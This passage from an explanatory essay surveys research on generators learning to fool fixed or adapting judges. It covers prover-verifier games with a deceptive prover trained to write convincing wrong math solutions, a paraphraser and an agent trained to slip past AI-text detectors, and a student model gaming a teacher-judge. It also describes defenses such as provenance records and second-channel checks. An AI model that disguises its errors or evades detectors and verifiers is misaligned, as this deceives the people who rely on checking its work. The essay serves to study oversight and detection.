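A preference reward is highest for the output people like most, even if people would rarely write it themselves. Suppose people use a list of three in 10% of their paragraphs, and raters slightly prefer paragraphs that contain one. A model trained only to please raters does best by including one in every paragraph, which makes the lists a sign of AI writing. A judge who compares the output with human writing can penalize the overuse.

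This works only for differences the judge detects. Unlike the judge in an adversarial network, the judges behind HAL, RealGen and the reward for passing as a user did not keep learning during training. A model can get high scores from a fixed judge by repeating whatever that judge rates most convincing.

Suppose a real user writes short replies 60% of the time, and a fixed judge rates short replies as slightly more human. A model trained on the judge's ratings might write only short replies. Each reply would pass on its own, but the real user would write ten in a row only about 0.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues guarded against this shortcut by penalizing replies much longer or shorter than the real one. Hasan and colleagues did not, and after HAL training, Qwen's ratings for brevity and several other traits varied less between conversations. Someone who reads many of its conversations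 might recognize that sameness.

### What practice might still teach

None of these studies tested whether practiced readers could recognize the trained models' writing. Chakrabarty's experts judged quality and style, and the people who judged tweets and replies had no practice on the models' writing. The five expert readers who recognized AI articles in 2025 might do better, but many of their cues are habits of AI assistants, and training a model to imitate human writing tends to remove those habits.

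Dawkins and colleagues' results with software give some idea of what practice would have to involve. They trained the same detector on tweets from different models, then tested it on tweets from the version of GPT-4o trained on 2,000 human examples.

| Source of the generated tweets the detector learned from | Accuracy on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on 800 human tweets | 69.4% |
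| The same fine-tuned model | 71.9% |

Training the detector on text from the ordinary model did not help, but training it on text from a similar fine-tuned model worked almost as well as training it on text from the model it was tested on. Both fine-tuned versions had learned from the same collection of tweets, however, which probably made it easier for the detector to transfer from one to the other. For some of the smaller models, the detector lost more accuracy when it was trained on one fine-tuned version and tested on another.

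People may not be able to perceive the differences that this detector used. If they can, they would still need to practice on labeled text from models fine-tuned to deceive people, and anyone who makes such a model has little reason to provide it. Someone who edits ChatGPT's writing every day learns an assistant's style instead.

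## 2023 to 2026: experiments in which both sides adapt

A judge can also learn from a generator's latest output. Between 2023 and 2026, several teams trained both judges and generators, sometimes over multiple rounds. All the trained judges were software, and people took part only as test subjects. Still, the results show what a judge needs in order to keep up, and one experiment suggests that this kind of training can keep a model's work easy for people to check.

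### A checker and two kinds of writer

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two OpenAI models on grade-school math problems. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a weaker one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. The verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

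The prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a helpful writer, and for incorrect ones when it played a deceptive writer. For each problem, the researchers compared every solution's score with the average for a batch. Suppose four deceptive solutions score 4, 3, 1 and 0, for an average of 2. The two below average get −1 whether or not they are right. The first gets +2 if it is wrong and −2 if it is right, and the second likewise gets +1 or −1.

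In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, including some by provers from earlier rounds. They then trained a new prover against it. Later verifiers could therefore learn from tricks that had worked in earlier rounds.

An ideal generative adversarial network produces output that its judge can't tell from real data. The deceptive writer can't do the equivalent, because a solution identical to a correct one would be correct and earn no reward for deception. There is always some difference that a capable enough judge could find. Kirchner and colleagues proved that in any stable outcome of an idealized game, the helpful writer is always right, and the verifier accepts its solutions and rejects every incorrect one. The proof doesn't guarantee this for real models, but their verifiers did become harder to fool. Over successive rounds,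 the deceptive writer needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions.

The results depended on the verifier's ability. When the verifier had a tenth of the usual computation, training became unstable and produced nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were hard to read.

The reward formula also mattered. With a different formula, the helpful and deceptive writers quickly developed distinct styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize the writer instead of checking the math. With their preferred formula, a very small classifier could tell the two writers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly at all in the last.

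### What people could check

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable, although most of its answers were still right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less heavily optimized ones.

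In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and got no feedback. After dropping four contractors who did no better than chance, Kirchner and colleagues had 15,983 judgments.

People judged the helpful writer's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been with the model's solutions before training. The later rounds therefore only restored clarity lost in the early ones. Over the course of training, the model also learned to solve more problems.

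The model trained for legibility achieved only about half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tries to avoid it by training one model to solve problems and then another to rewrite the solutions so they are easy to check.

People's accuracy on the deceptive writer's solutions fell over the rounds. OpenAI's examples show how the errors changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early deceptive solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in it is correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the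 mistake.

The evidence for this decline is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which 10 people had a minute to judge each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have made them better at judging later solutions, but fatigue could explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues themselves call the pilot potentially flawed.

The same pilot included a prover that was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, much as ordinary preference training rewards a high score. Retraining the verifier generally made it harder to exploit, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly, so a better automatic judge doesn't necessarily make a model's work easier for people to judge.

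### Detectors trained against a rewriter

Researchers have used similar contests to train detectors of AI writing. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) paired a detector with a paraphraser, a model that rewrites text. The paraphraser received a larger reward when the detector rated its text as more likely to be human-written. The detector then learned from human text, the original AI text and the rewritten versions, and the cycle repeated until the detector stopped improving.

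Hu and colleagues tested the detector on text rewritten by GPT-3.5, which had played no part in the training. The detector's AUROC was 0.857, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best of six other detectors scored 0.651. On AI text that had not been rewritten, it scored 0.856, slightly worse than the best alternative's 0.904.

Training against an adapting opponent had prepared RADAR for rewritten text, but this advantage didn't carry over to newer models. When Russell and colleagues ran RADAR on the articles that their expert readers judged, it caught 20 of 30 by GPT-4o, 3 of 30 that GPT-4o had written and reworded, and none of the 90 by Claude and o1-pro. These figures use a strict criterion, so they aren't directly comparable with an AUROC, but missing all 90 articles is a clear failure. RADAR had been trained on text from models with at most 7 billion parameters.

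Other systems that update both sides include *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) and an unrelated fake-news detector called *RADAR* (2026). In *RADAR*, the generator learns from its fake articles that fooled the detector, and the detector then learns from a new set of fakes.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) compared two ways for a detector to adapt. In each of three rounds, an AI agent looked for ways to get generated sentences past the current detector. Before the next round began, one detector learned from labeled examples of the agent's earlier output. The other also adjusted to the unlabeled sentences it had to judge.

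| Detector in the third round | Generated sentences caught | Human sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from earlier rounds | 49% | 11% |
| Also adjusted to the new sentences | 99% | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracies. Both detectors flagged about the same share of human sentences, so the second wasn't simply more likely to flag sentences regardless of their source.

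The second detector used some text known to be human and an unlabeled mix of human and generated text. It searched for a rule that accepted the known human text and rejected as much of the mix as possible. Human sentences in the mix should resemble the known ones and pass, so most of what the rule rejects should be generated. This works only if human and generated text still differ and the mix contains enough text made in the same way.

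The order of moves was crucial. An evader can keep trying against a fixed detector until something gets through, and the agent did so in every round, although it needed more attempts in later rounds. The second detector adjusted after the new text arrived, and the agent had no chance to respond. Ren and colleagues still think that a constantly changing detector might be even harder to beat.

A commercial detector can miss much of a new model's writing until the detector is updated. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34% of the scientific abstracts GPT-5.4 had written, although it caught almost all of those by older models. Pangram did much better after an update in May. The company had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's writing at the time of the release, so the problem may have been specific to these abstracts or the way Ren and colleagues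 produced them.

### Image generators and detectors that improve together

What a detector learns about flaws can help a generator remove them, and detection can improve with what a generator learns about realistic images. In *GenShield*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that compared base models with assistants) combined detection and generation in one model. It describes what looks wrong in a generated image, repairs it, and checks the result until it finds nothing left to fix.

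Learning to repair images made the model a better detector. It was 96.4% accurate when trained on detection alone and 98.8% accurate when also trained on repair, which is about two-thirds fewer errors. The main detection test used output from ordinary generators, not images that the model had repaired.

Twenty volunteers also looked for structural errors, physical impossibilities and distortions in repaired images. On average, they found each kind of problem in 16% of GenShield's images, compared with 74% for the model it was built on. Nobody asked them to tell the repaired images from real photographs, so the test doesn't show whether people would have believed the images.

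### When fooling a judge takes real skill

A generator may be able to pass only by doing good work. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* tested this on tasks with checkable answers. A small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, received a higher reward when a stronger teacher model rated the student's answer as likely to be the teacher's own. The student was not given any correct answers or examples of the teacher's work, yet it became more accurate in most of the tests.

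| Task | Accuracy before training | Change with DeepSeek V4 Flash as teacher | Change with GPT-5 Mini as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 57.9% | +12.4 points | +13.3 points |
| Math | 55.7% | +13.0 points | −22.7 points |
| Programming | 38.8% | +5.4 points | +6.9 points |
| Database queries | 47.9% | +11.9 points | +15.6 points |

The DeepSeek figures are averages over three runs, while each GPT-5 Mini figure comes from a single run.

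The method worked because the teacher's guesses about who had written an answer depended heavily on whether it was right. The researchers made small edits that turned the student's correct answers into wrong ones. DeepSeek scored the correct version higher in at least 91.5% of comparisons, and adding a harmless opening line affected the score much less. In the math and commonsense tasks, however, the edit changed only the final answer, so the scores may have reflected the contradiction between that answer and the explanation.

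The score also gave partial credit. When all of the student's programs for a problem failed, and two of them were compared, the one that passed more tests got the higher score 62% of the time. A reward based only on full correctness would have given them all the same reward.

GPT-5 Mini already mistook 85% of the student's math answers for its own before training, so the student had little to gain from better math. The student also drifted into a way of writing its answers that the grading software didn't accept. The fall in math scores may therefore reflect formatting more than mathematical ability, but it shows that a model can keep fooling its judge while failing at its task.

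A little algebra shows when a judge's approval rewards skill. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers the judge accepts, and c the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Then

acceptance = p × a + (1 − p) × c

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and the judge accepts 90% of those. If the judge accepts only 20% of wrong answers, raising accuracy by 10 percentage points raises overall acceptance by 7 points. If the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers, it raises acceptance by only 1 point. The model could gain much more by making its errors convincing. If the judge went from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 80%, overall acceptance would rise by 30 points with no improvement in accuracy.

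Fooling a judge therefore takes skill when the judge rarely accepts wrong answers and the model can't easily learn to disguise them. DeepSeek was a good judge of this student because it was 26 to 41 points more accurate on the same tasks. The hurried evaluators in Wen's experiment accepted roughly half or more of the trained models' wrong answers, so they were not good judges.

It also matters whom the model is trained to pass for. A student model has to get most math problems right to pass for a teacher that gets 96% of them right, but a model can pass for an ordinary person online without being right about anything, and HAL's reward even favored typos. A generator that learns to make realistic photographs gets better at its task, which makes its fakes harder for viewers to spot.

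The teacher in this study was also fixed. With longer training, the student might have found ways to fool it without getting better at the tasks. In several cases, the student's accuracy peaked before training ended.

### How fast each side learns

People can quickly get better at spotting fake images. In *Human detection of machine manipulated media*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2019) told participants after each guess whether they had correctly identified a manipulated image. Participants' accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points over ten images. Later lessons on generated faces and pictures took between five minutes and an hour.

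A round of machine training can take longer. In *UniGenDet*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator and a detector together for about 12 hours, then spent about six hours on eight processors adjusting the generator with the detector's help. Ren and colleagues trained a text detector in about 20 minutes on one processor.

The bigger difference is that a developer can copy a retrained generator to every user at once, while each person has to learn separately. A half-hour lesson for a million people would take 500,000 hours of their time, and a new generator could make another lesson necessary.

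People also start late, because somebody has to notice the new generator, collect labeled examples of its output and work out what to teach. Collecting examples is fairly easy for a public model, since anyone can generate them, but not for one that a fraudster has privately fine-tuned.

Reliable examples of human work are becoming scarce too. Text written before 2022 is safely human, but the way people write changes over time. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and found that it wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from that year as AI, and 27% of those from 2020. AI can't have caused the difference, since both sets were written before 2022. People who learn what human writing looks like from old examples might make similar mistakes, although nobody tested this.

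No published study seems to have alternated between retraining people and retraining a generator over several rounds. In HumanGAN, a 2019 experiment with synthetic vowels, Fujii and colleagues updated the generator using listeners' ratings, without using real speech during training, but didn't train the listeners. Studies of lessons and feedback train people while the generator stays the same. Nobody has measured whether people keep their gains from one round after the generator's next update, or whether each new round of practice helps less than the one before.

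### What favors people

People have some advantages that these contests leave out, such as being able to pool their judgments. The expert readers' majority vote caught every article that o1-pro had written to avoid known signs of AI writing, while the detectors GPTZero and Binoculars caught 47% and at most 7%, respectively.

A person can also compare many items from one source, and small differences add up. Ren and colleagues cite a report about two professors who asked students to admit to using AI without permission. Unusually many replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize", which suggested that many students had used AI to write their apologies. The professors could notice this pattern only because they had many replies to compare, since the phrase proves nothing in a single email.

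When people question a chatbot live, they can invent new questions after its developer has finished training it. Strange, unexpected messages worked best in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. Kirchner and colleagues expect that a verifier would need far fewer training examples if it could exchange several messages with a prover.

Most developers aren't trying to fool anyone, so their assistants tend to keep a recognizable style. Some developers may also train models to be easy to check, though the legibility tax gives them a reason not to. Neither helps much against someone who adapts a model for fraud.

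### Checks that don't depend on looking

When looking at an item isn't enough, people can check where it came from. A provenance record is a digitally signed note that a camera or editing program attaches to a file, describing how the file was made and edited. Software that checks the record can detect when someone has altered the file without a valid new signature. This works however realistic fakes become, but many files have no record, and taking a screenshot removes the record.

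A missing camera record is weak evidence that an image is generated. Suppose 5% of images are generated, no generated image has a valid camera record, and 10% of real photographs do. An image with a record is certainly real, but one without a record is only 5.5% likely to be generated, up from 5%. A record also can't show that a caption is true, and someone can get a valid record for a fake by photographing it on a screen with a real camera.

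AI companies can also store what their models write and later search for a passage close to a suspicious text. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Krishna and colleagues whose title calls retrieval "an effective defense" against paraphrasing. Retrieval works only if the company keeps the records and lets others search them, and it can't cover a model that someone runs privately. Watermarks also need the developer's cooperation, and Hu and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat detection even when the original text was watermarked.

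People can confirm what they see or hear through a second channel without the cooperation of the generator's developer. Someone who gets an alarming voice message from a relative can call the relative on a number they already have, rather than one given in the message, which the forger might answer. When the fake picture of the Lancaster bridge appeared, trains had to wait while inspectors settled the matter by examining the bridge. There seems to be little controlled evidence on how often people make such checks or how much fraud the checks prevent.

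The equivalent for correctness is to test the answer without relying on the explanation. The test has to be thorough, because a wrong program can pass the few tests a hurried person writes, as happened in Wen's experiment. Simple problems often allow a complete test. For example, if Shawna's father is 75, then Shawna is 15 and Aliya is 5, but the problem says Aliya is 3, so 75 is wrong.
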